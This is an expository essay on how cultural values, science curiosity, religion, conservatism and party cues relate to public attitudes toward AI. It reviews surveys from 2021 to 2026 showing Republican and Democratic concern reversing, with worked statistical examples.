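A taste for surprising findings is also different from a taste for accurate ones. Surprising results conflict with what people had good reason to expect, so they are more often wrong. A reader who always picks the surprising story about AI might escape her group's bias and still end up with a distorted picture. Dawson et al. (2024) found that curiosity, along with several other traits and attitudes, was more strongly related than numerical skill to people's ability to judge how reliable evidence is. Whether curiosity narrows political gaps is a separate question, but this finding makes it less likely that curious people are merely attracted to novelty.

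No independent team appears to have published an attempt to replicate the main experiment. The result needs replication because its margin of error allows for an effect anywhere from 13 to 51 points, and because the finding that numeracy increases political bias looked at least as solid before other researchers failed to reproduce it. That failure also weakens Kahan's case that curiosity is exceptional in not making reasoning more partisan. Kahan himself said only that his result added some weight to one hypothesis over its rival.

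### Trying to make people curious

In 2018 the Cultural Cognition Project proposed a research program on whether teachers could instill science curiosity and which messages would arouse it even in people who have little. Kahan acknowledged in Scientific American that there were "no proven protocols" for using curiosity to reduce conflict between groups.

The psychologist Todd Kashdan has since tried something similar with political curiosity. *A curiosity intervention to increase open-mindedness and reduce political polarization* (Kashdan, 2025) announced the work, and a column in Jewish World Review describes an exercise in which people wrote letters that nobody received. Afterward, the writers had a stronger impression that members of their own party valued diverse views, and they were modestly more curious.

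The exercise may have worked by changing what people thought their group expected of them. If so, curiosity and group loyalty need not be opposites, as Kahan's account implies. A person who believes that her party admires open-mindedness can look into the other side's evidence without risking her standing. But a small rise in curiosity does not show that the gap between the groups' factual beliefs has narrowed. Researchers would have to assign people at random to an exercise like this one, then measure whether the groups' factual beliefs converged and whether they became more accurate. They would also have to measure again weeks later, since an exercise may make people curious for a while without changing the lasting disposition that the scale measures.

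### Would curiosity matter for AI?

No published study seems to have tested whether science curiosity changes the gap between political or cultural groups' views of AI. *Antidote for partisanship?* (2017), Yale's announcement of the 2017 paper, said it was unclear whether the pattern would extend to other controversies.

The closest evidence comes from a February 2020 survey of 502 users of everyday AI tools in Taiwan. Researchers asked respondents how closely they followed science news, how much they thought they knew about AI, and how they felt about eight political issues, including same-sex marriage and the death penalty. Respondents also took a 16-point test of knowledge about AI.

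More liberal respondents saw somewhat less risk in AI, but politics was not significantly related to how beneficial they thought it was. People who followed science news saw more benefits, and those who did well on the knowledge test supported regulation more strongly. People who merely believed they knew a lot saw less risk. The researchers concluded that news use, knowledge and respect for scientific authority predicted attitudes better than ideology did.

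This is weak evidence about curiosity. Following science news may reflect curiosity, but the survey relied on self-reported attention, the kind of measure Landrum and colleagues were trying to improve on. The knowledge test also overlapped with the attitudes it was supposed to explain. Respondents lost points if they said that AI could already feel emotion or take over the world, so anyone who held those views counted as less informed. Nearly four in five respondents had a university degree, and the survey took place well before chatbots became widespread. The researchers suspected that ideology would matter more as AI became more powerful.

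They reported how news use, knowledge and ideology each related to attitudes, but not whether news use or knowledge had different effects on liberals and conservatives. The finding that ideology is a weak predictor overall does not rule this out, because knowledge could make one side more worried and the other less so, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

A direct test would need a regression with an interaction term, which allows the gap between groups to vary with curiosity:

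R = β₀ + β₁G + β₂C + β₃K + β₄(G × C) + β₅(G × K) + error

R is a person's estimate of some AI risk, such as the percentage chance that an AI system will cause a major disaster within ten years. G is the person's group, coded −½ for one and +½ for the other. C is science curiosity and K is science comprehension, both measured in standard deviations from the average. For people of average comprehension, the gap between the groups is β₁ + β₄C.

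If β₁ is 10 and β₄ is −4, the groups' estimates are 14 points apart among people one standard deviation below average in curiosity and 6 points apart among people one standard deviation above. If β₄ is zero, curiosity does not affect the gap, even if β₂ is large and curious people in both groups are much more worried. β₅ measures whether the gap widens with comprehension. To test whether curiosity offsets that effect, as Kahan suggested, the researchers would also need to include C × K and the product of all three variables.

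Such a study would have to be fairly large. In this example, if individual estimates typically fall about 25 points from the model's prediction, about 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap between groups. Detecting the 4-point change in that gap would take more than 1,200 people, and more still if the measure of curiosity is imprecise. Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The original scale required a long questionnaire full of decoy items, but *Reducing the administrative demands of the science curiosity scale* reports that a four-question version performed well in three national surveys.

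Researchers using the scale to study AI would need to check its questions closely, because the original counted interest in new technologies as a sign of science curiosity. People who enjoy new technology probably already like AI more, so curiosity could appear to reduce worry about AI when enthusiasm for technology is the real cause. The researchers would also have to choose groups that disagree about the AI question they ask, which Democrats and Republicans do not always do.

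## Surveys of cultural values and attitudes to AI

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether cultural worldviews predict opinions about AI, a survey of 3,524 American adults in April and May 2021. An online panel recruited the respondents to match the population on age, gender, race and region. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year and a half later, so the answers are a baseline from before most people had talked to an AI system. About 45% of respondents thought AI would benefit them personally, and about the same share thought it would benefit society, but few had strong opinions.

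### How the 2021 survey worked

Respondents first answered four questions on each of four values. The questions on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's worldview scales. The researchers added general risk aversion and techno-skepticism (discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it). The survey mentioned AI only after these questions, so that opinions about AI would not affect the answers about values. Respondents then rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully, or have the government regulate it. They answered the same questions about three of six applications, which included medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

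The researchers analyzed the answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together. The model estimates each value from what a person's four answers about it have in common, and treats the rest of each answer as noise. The researchers assumed that values and demographic traits influence support for using or governing AI both directly and through perceived benefit. A computer then estimates the strength of each influence by making the correlations implied by the model as close as possible to those in the data.

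A value can therefore affect support directly or by changing how much benefit a person sees in AI:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on perceived benefit × effect of perceived benefit on support)

Suppose one standard deviation more techno-skepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.4 points, and each point of perceived benefit raises support for using AI by 0.5 points. Techno-skepticism then has an indirect effect on support, through perceived benefit, of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. If its direct effect is −0.1, the total effect is −0.3. In the survey, the effects of values and demographic traits on support for using AI were split about evenly between direct effects and indirect effects through perceived benefit. Perceived benefit had much less influence on whether people wanted AI managed or regulated.

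To find out how much the values mattered, the researchers fitted the model again without the arrows from values. They then compared how much of the variation in people's answers each version explained:

| Opinion | Explained without values | Explained with values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| People should use AI | 46.1% | 47.0% |
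| AI needs careful management | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Adding cultural values to the model more than doubled the share of variation it explained for every opinion except support for using AI. Perceived benefit was in both versions of the model and already predicted that support closely. The researchers also advised caution about the result for support, because the model fitted it less well.

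The improvement is only partly evidence for cultural cognition. The researchers removed all four values at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from Kahan's two scales. People counted as techno-skeptics if they agreed with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and unsurprisingly they expected less from AI. In *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, Mansell, Beyer and colleagues call measures of technological optimism tautological because they explain support for one technology by people's feelings about technology in general.

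The directions of the arrows are also assumptions. As O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge, models with different arrows can fit the same data equally well.

### Why egalitarians' support for AI is a problem for the theory

Individualism predicted more support for AI, as expected from cultural theory. But egalitarianism also generally predicted more support, as well as more perceived personal benefit, even though egalitarians are usually more suspicious of new technologies than other people are.

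O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Someone who thinks managers discriminate might hope a computer program would be fairer. Egalitarians in the general public even tended to support AI weapons more, perhaps because the survey told them that such weapons could keep soldiers out of danger.

If this explanation is right, people's values influence their opinions about AI, but the direction depends on what they have heard about AI. That fits Kahan's theory, but the theory would have fitted just as well if egalitarians had been alarmed about AI, so the result does little to support it.

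The reversal may also be partly a product of the method. The model estimated the effect of egalitarianism among people who were equally techno-skeptical, but one of the statements used to measure techno-skepticism was a typical egalitarian complaint, that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. Controlling for techno-skepticism may therefore have removed egalitarians' usual suspicion of industry from the estimate, leaving only their more favorable views of AI.

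The wording of the questions is another possible cause. Kahan's short scale mixes statements for and against each value, but it proved unreliable in two small pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only statements in favor of each value. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would then score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also say they supported AI. Risk-averse people also supported AI more, again the reverse of the usual pattern, which makes a measurement problem more plausible. However, removing inattentive respondents changed the results little.

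Finally, the study measured individualism and egalitarianism one at a time, not in the combinations that define Kahan's cultural groups. Because both values predicted support for AI, their effects could cancel out when researchers compare the main opponents over climate change, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Suppose each standard deviation of either value adds 0.2 points to support:

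| Cultural group | Individualism | Egalitarianism | Difference from average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Egalitarian individualists | +1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

In this example, the groups that disagree about climate change would agree about AI, and the disagreement about AI would be between two groups that accounts of American politics rarely discuss. The example also assumes that the effects of the values can be added together, but Kahan's theory allows a combination of values to have an effect that neither value has alone. Testing for that would require an interaction term, which the 2021 model did not include.

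### Conservatism and the perceived risk of AI

Conservative respondents in the 2021 survey supported AI less than liberals did. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) attributes this kind of gap to conservatives' greater sensitivity to risk, which need not involve group loyalty.

In their first study, 400 people recruited on Mechanical Turk read about the promise and dangers of AI. They then rated how risky it would be to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. A person one standard deviation more socially conservative was, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases and 0.19 less comfortable with AI driving cars. More conservative people also considered both uses riskier. Among people who perceived the same risk, conservatism no longer clearly predicted comfort.

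If sensitivity to risk is the reason, conservatives should object less when little is at stake. In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with each of 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to flying planes. More conservative people trusted AI slightly less with tasks that another group had rated as consequential, but not with the others. The third study asked 502 people about either self-driving cars or music recommendations. More conservative people perceived greater risk only for the cars.

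The last two studies tested ways to make conservatives more favorable to AI in healthcare. In one, 400 Americans read an argument based either on fair access to care or on purity, a value that psychologists associate with conservatism. The purity argument was that AI would reduce the number of infected and diseased people. It did not persuade conservatives significantly better than the fairness argument, and it persuaded liberals less well. In the other, 200 conservatives read either a fairness argument or one that appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty to America. Average support was almost identical, at 6.26 and 6.23.

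These failures do not rule out group loyalty, because the arguments came from university researchers. Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative might have been more persuasive. They also acknowledge that conservatives may dislike the companies that make AI, which many conservatives regard as liberal and hostile to their views. Such dislike would be closer to identity protection than to general sensitivity to risk.

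Sensitivity to risk is also hard to reconcile with other evidence as an explanation. American conservatives worry less than liberals about climate change. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservative respondents were more supportive than others of AI for predictive policing and autonomous weapons, where someone could lose their freedom or life because of a mistake. Conservatives' trust in the police and the military may matter more in these cases than how serious the consequences could be.

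Conservatism was also a weak predictor of comfort with AI. On its own, it explained 1% to 4% of the variation in Castelo and Ward's first study. Women in the same study were about 10 points less comfortable with AI than men on a 100-point scale.

In Canada, the relationship may be reversed. Mansell and colleagues surveyed about 5,400 Toronto residents in June and July 2023, after a mayoral election. People further to the right were slightly more supportive of AI and more likely to want its use encouraged. After the researchers controlled for age, education, income, familiarity with AI and other traits, support was only 0.04 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation further to the right.

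Support did not rise steadily from left to right across the parties. Liberal voters were more supportive than average, and voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party were less supportive. Voters for the People's Party, on the populist right, appeared to be the least supportive among voters for the five main parties, but the sample included only 76 of them. Mansell and colleagues suggest that populist voters on the left and right may worry more about losing jobs to automation, but they did not test this.

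The Toronto sample was not random, and more than half of the respondents had voted Liberal, compared with about a third of Canadian voters. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that a conservative temperament produces the same reaction to AI everywhere. The answers also depended on the question. Although 61% of respondents supported the use of AI in general, more wanted its use restricted (47%) than encouraged (38%).

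### Beliefs about winners and losers

General support for AI combines what people expect to happen with how they feel about it. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Public Opinion Quarterly, 2026), the political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and their colleagues asked 6,056 people in the United States and Canada specifically about AI's effects on the economy, such as whether it would replace workers or make them more productive. The survey took place in November 2023 and also covered wages and hiring, according to *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026).

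The researchers sorted people with latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups whose members tend to give similar answers. It assumes that once a person's group is known, her answer to one question gives no further information about her answers to the others. The probability of a set of answers is then:

P(answers) = Σₖ (share of people in group k × probability of each answer in group k, multiplied together)

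The computer estimates the size of each group and its typical answers, then calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each group. Suppose 40% of people belong to a group that expects AI to take jobs. In that group, 90% say AI will replace workers and 80% say it will lower wages, compared with 30% and 20% of everyone else. The probability that a respondent is in the group and gives both answers is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. The probability that a respondent is outside the group and gives both answers is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. Someone who gives both answers therefore has an 89% chance of belonging to the group (0.288 / 0.324).

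Borwein and colleagues identified four types of belief:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people predict.
- Uncertains do not know what to expect.

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) reported in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers. In the United States, Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic. Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt through education and retraining.

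This is stronger evidence of a divide over facts than surveys of general support can provide, because whether AI lowers wages is mainly an empirical question. Identity protection could explain why a belief about AI predicts opinions on immigration, since it tends to produce clusters of unrelated beliefs. But someone who expects AI to make jobs scarce could also reasonably want fewer people competing for them.

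People may also form these beliefs from what they see at work and then choose a party that promises to protect them. Self-interest is not a complete explanation, because in the 2021 survey people in manual jobs expected more benefit from AI that automates labor than others did. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that many American workers think automation threatens other people's jobs more than their own.

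A person's position or information may affect their views about AI, as well as their party. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology would complement workers, while constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers. Differences in the makeup of the two groups did not fully explain the gap.

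Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the existing divisions over AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but describes AI as not yet strongly polarizing. Both could be right, because a belief can be more common in one party than another without party members expecting it of each other.

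*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026), another latent class analysis, found that politics explained very little. It used an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults and grouped them by their concern about six risks, including bias, impersonation and job loss, and by their general attitudes to AI. The largest group, 43% of adults, was mostly "very concerned" about each risk, and another 29% were mostly "extremely concerned". Only 11% were in the least worried group.

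Party, ideology and demographic traits together barely predicted which group a person belonged to, with a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means no improvement over guessing from group sizes. Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being in the most alarmed group. But among people with the same party and demographic traits, self-described liberals had slightly higher odds of being in that group than conservatives did. Men had roughly double the odds of being in the least worried group.

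Rafe and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for cultural theory, because the people most alarmed about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers more serious than other respondents did. But the survey had no questions about cultural values, and cultural theory predicts that people worry about some dangers and not others. People who rate both AI and road dangers as serious may simply be anxious, or may tend to choose the strongest answer on any scale.

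### Religion

Religious identity might influence attitudes to AI more than party identity does, because many religions teach that humans have a special place in creation. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI. The researchers measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. They then asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat, and tested three possible reasons for the link: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God".

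The researchers suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may both influence attitudes to AI. Only the first involves identity protection. Someone who sincerely believes that humans should not imitate God's creation has a moral reason to dislike AI, whether or not others in her church agree. Researchers could separate the two influences by comparing equally devout people whose congregations hold different views of AI.

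Religious people may reject some uses of AI and welcome others. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, cite the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that resistance and openness can exist in the same communities.

AI could also influence religious belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction. If this happens outside experiments, people who spend more time with AI may become less religious, and that alone could make religious people look more hostile to AI in a survey.

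### Loyalty or sincere values

As with worry about AI, a gap in support may come from different values or from different beliefs about the facts. Suppose egalitarians are 20 percentage points more likely than hierarchists to support an AI tool that screens job applicants. Both groups may think the tool has a 60% chance of reducing discrimination, but egalitarians may care more about reducing it. Or both may care equally, but egalitarians may put the chance at 80% because everyone around them does. A survey that measures only support would show the same gap in either case.

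Many questions in these surveys are about policy, where sincere values ought to affect the answer. In the 2021 survey, older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of using it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. They seem to have applied their general opinion of government to a new subject, since people who wanted to defend a dislike of AI would have had reason to favor regulation.

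Identity protection is also less likely because that survey dates from 2021. Few Americans had strong opinions about AI then, so people probably risked little by disagreeing with their friends about it.

The later surveys are harder to interpret because by 2023 people had heard more about AI from politicians and the news. Surveys repeated over time could help show whether people adopt their party's beliefs about AI or choose a party that shares the beliefs they already have. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Magistro to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, and notes that no existing dataset tracks these attitudes. The surveys would be most useful here if they followed the same people throughout. Even then, they would show when beliefs changed, but not whether party loyalty had affected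 how people judged the evidence.

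## How party differences over AI have moved since 2021

In 2021, when Pew Research Center first asked Americans whether AI worried them, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By the fall of 2026, Democrats were more worried on several measures. People's values presumably changed little in those five years, so values cannot easily explain the reversal. Party cues might explain it, but so might trust in whoever governs, news about AI, or changes in who belongs to each party.

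### The reversal

Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats (Tech Brew, 2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the shares in 2025 were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Pew published that result in November, but it had surveyed the 5,023 respondents between June 9 and 15, less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office.

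Opinions about the people who might control AI changed more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a 2024 survey with one from February 17 to 23, 2026. By the second survey, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in both the government and the companies.

| Pew question | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | about 46% | 31% |
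| | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The reputations of some AI companies also split along party lines. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the 100 most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only 1 point.

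By September 2026 the parties also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious in a survey from September 18 to 21. A week later the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

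It is less clear which side moved. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats between 2023 and 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which groups people by ideology rather than party, reports that the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

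### Why polls show both agreement and division

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) call AI "not a polarized issue" in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. On a five-point scale, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings.

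That survey took place eleven months before YouGov's, so the parties may have moved apart in between. But the choice of question can produce either picture even when the date is the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives detailed results from a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) adds a question from the same survey about Trump and Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. The same people gave all of these answers:

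| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| AI will be bad for the economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| I oppose new data centers in my area | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

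Annenberg describes the demand for regulation as bipartisan because majorities of both parties said the government had done too little. That is accurate, but the 24-point gap between the parties is still large. Respondents were also judging the current government's record, which gives Republicans a reason to say it has done enough.

The 65-point gap mostly reflects what people think of Harris and Trump, but it was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the parties were 75 or 76 points apart. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do."

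Republicans and Democrats tend to agree more on goals than on what to give up for them. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Hardly anyone would want the opposite, and the question doesn't mention any tradeoff. Saying that AI is developing too fast comes closer to asking for a slowdown, which Trump opposes because he says it would give China an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely to give high priority to competing with China and growing the economy, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm.

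In a Politico poll that month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

Party gaps also shrink when almost everyone agrees, but that does not fully explain the consensus on human control. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party. Since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, the average Democrat would be about 0.6 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. About 80% of adults considered human control highly important. If the same worry determined those answers, the figures would have been roughly 88% for Democrats and 72% for Republicans.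 The parties instead gave similar answers, so the two questions probably measure different things.

Polls about which party would handle AI better are even less consistent. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), voters chose the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

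Many people may not have a firm opinion about which party is better on AI. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, and 84% of Republicans picked their own. When AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better on AI. If opinions about AI had become a sign of party membership, more of those supporters would probably have known which party to choose.

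### State legislators before the parties took sides

Voters cannot follow party leaders who have not yet taken a position. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied politicians at that early stage. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states took the survey.

Among these legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate AI and about some of its uses:

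| Legislators' opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Formal government regulation is better than softer oversight or self-regulation | 67% | 38% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits for autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits for police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits for personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits for self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

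Only about 2% of the legislators responded, and about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. A survey this small could easily miss a real difference of 15 points between the parties. The evidence that the parties agree is therefore weaker than the evidence that they disagree about weapons and policing, where the gaps were more than 30 points.

In 2021, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters, but Republican legislators were no more worried than Democratic ones. Voters and legislators answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to doubt that Republican voters got their early worry from their representatives.

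Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and found that party conflict depended largely on which older dispute a bill raised. In Idaho, a Republican proposed barring courts from using AI tools to assess defendants before trial unless the tools had been shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. He dropped the requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the tools worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

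In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. But in 2021, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes. The next year, some Republicans supported limits on facial recognition. Six academics testified for those limits, and the opposing witnesses were an industry representative and a representative of Clearview AI, which sells the technology.

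Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping," in which advocates for a bill look for the policy area where it will meet the least resistance. They studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe any that party conflict had stopped.

A Republican who always opposes reporting requirements for businesses needs no cue to oppose one for AI. The same may be true of voters. According to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, Democrats in a 2025 poll were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry it covered. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Some of the difference between the parties over AI may come from their older difference over the environment.

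### Did voters follow party leaders?

If party cues moved opinion, voters should have moved toward their party leaders' position after the leaders took one. The timing partly fits, since Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned between 2023 and June 2025, a period in which Trump took office and embraced AI. Castelo and Ward's 2021 explanation, that conservatives are more sensitive to risk, does not easily account for a gap that closed within two years.

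The different reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic are also consistent with partisans taking cues from party leaders. Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans may have been slower to warm to a company in conflict with their president. But Democrats may also have approved of the refusal, which would have kept the party gap over Anthropic small even without cues from party leaders.

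Opinion about data centers does not fit well with identity-protective reasoning. Annenberg surveyed its respondents again in June and July 2026, and 1,241 people answered both times. The share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of Democrats rose from 57% to 69%. Republicans turned against local construction at least as sharply as Democrats, even though their president supported the industry, perhaps because they were more concerned about their electricity bills.

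Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 offer another test because they have dates and did not all point the same way:

- On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported.
- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

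The September polls by YouGov and AP-NORC began within ten days of the "hoax" remark. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans had told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, which was almost the same for Democrats but 14 points lower for Republicans than in YouGov's May poll.

This looks like the effect of a cue, but the comparison is weak. Two organizations polled different samples, and their respondents used the answer options differently. In AP-NORC's poll, 8% said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 2% in YouGov's. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown in September, so Trump's remark was not the only new signal. At least some of the division predated his remark. By September 15, one day after he made it, YouGov had already published its finding that 61% of liberals and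 44% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity.

A pollster could learn more by asking the September questions again in the same words. If Republicans became more willing to accept rules after Trump's comment about guardrails, and less willing after his speech against robust regulation, his cues would explain the changes better than a steady flow of alarming news would. Other events in those weeks could also have affected opinion, but researchers can avoid that problem by assigning cues at random in an experiment.

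### Trust in whoever governs

The party gap reversed most clearly on confidence in government, probably mainly because people distrust the other party's president. In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of government than Democrats were. By February 2026, they were 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. The equivalent swing for companies was 13 points.

Trust in foreign regulators also seems to depend partly on politics. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

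Lower trust in government can make someone more worried about AI without changing her view of the technology. Suppose a Democrat thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if the government fails to regulate it, and no chance otherwise. If she thought that failure was 50% likely under Biden and now thinks it is 80% likely under Trump, her estimate of the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 16%.

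Her reasoning is sound if she is right about the two administrations. But party loyalty may have shaped her view of them, and pollsters cannot tell whether it did if they ask only how worried she is. They could separate her view of AI from her view of the government by asking how dangerous AI would be under a specific set of rules, whoever was in office.

### News, age and party membership

New information, such as the release of ChatGPT, could explain why concern rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023, by about 13 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. It is a poorer explanation for why one party then became more worried and the other less, because the same news should move both in the same direction. Either Democrats and Republicans heard different news, or they interpreted it differently. Identity protection could cause them to interpret it differently, but so could different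 prior beliefs.

Age may also have contributed to the party shift. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a survey conducted June 22 to 28, 2026, that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Among people aged 30 and older, most of the rise in concern since 2021 came in the first two years, but concern among younger adults was still growing. Axios suggests this may help explain the party shift, since younger voters lean left.

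Age mattered more than party on some questions. In Annenberg's first survey of 2026, 53% of people under 30 and 32% of those 65 and older expected AI's overall impact to be negative, a gap of 21 points, compared with 7 between the parties. But a difference in the parties' age makeup alone would not create a large gap between them. If people under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, and were 20 points more worried than everyone else in their party, Democrats would be only 2 points more worried overall. Age could explain a larger gap only if young Democrats had become much more worried than young Republicans.

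Finally, average concern among Republicans may have fallen because voters who were relaxed about AI joined the party after 2023, even if nobody became less worried. But for switching alone to lower concern from 59% to 50%, assuming only 30% of the newcomers were concerned, newcomers would have to make up almost a third of the party by June 2025. Switching may explain part of the decline, but probably not most of it. Surveys that follow the same people could measure this directly by grouping people by the party they belonged to at the start.

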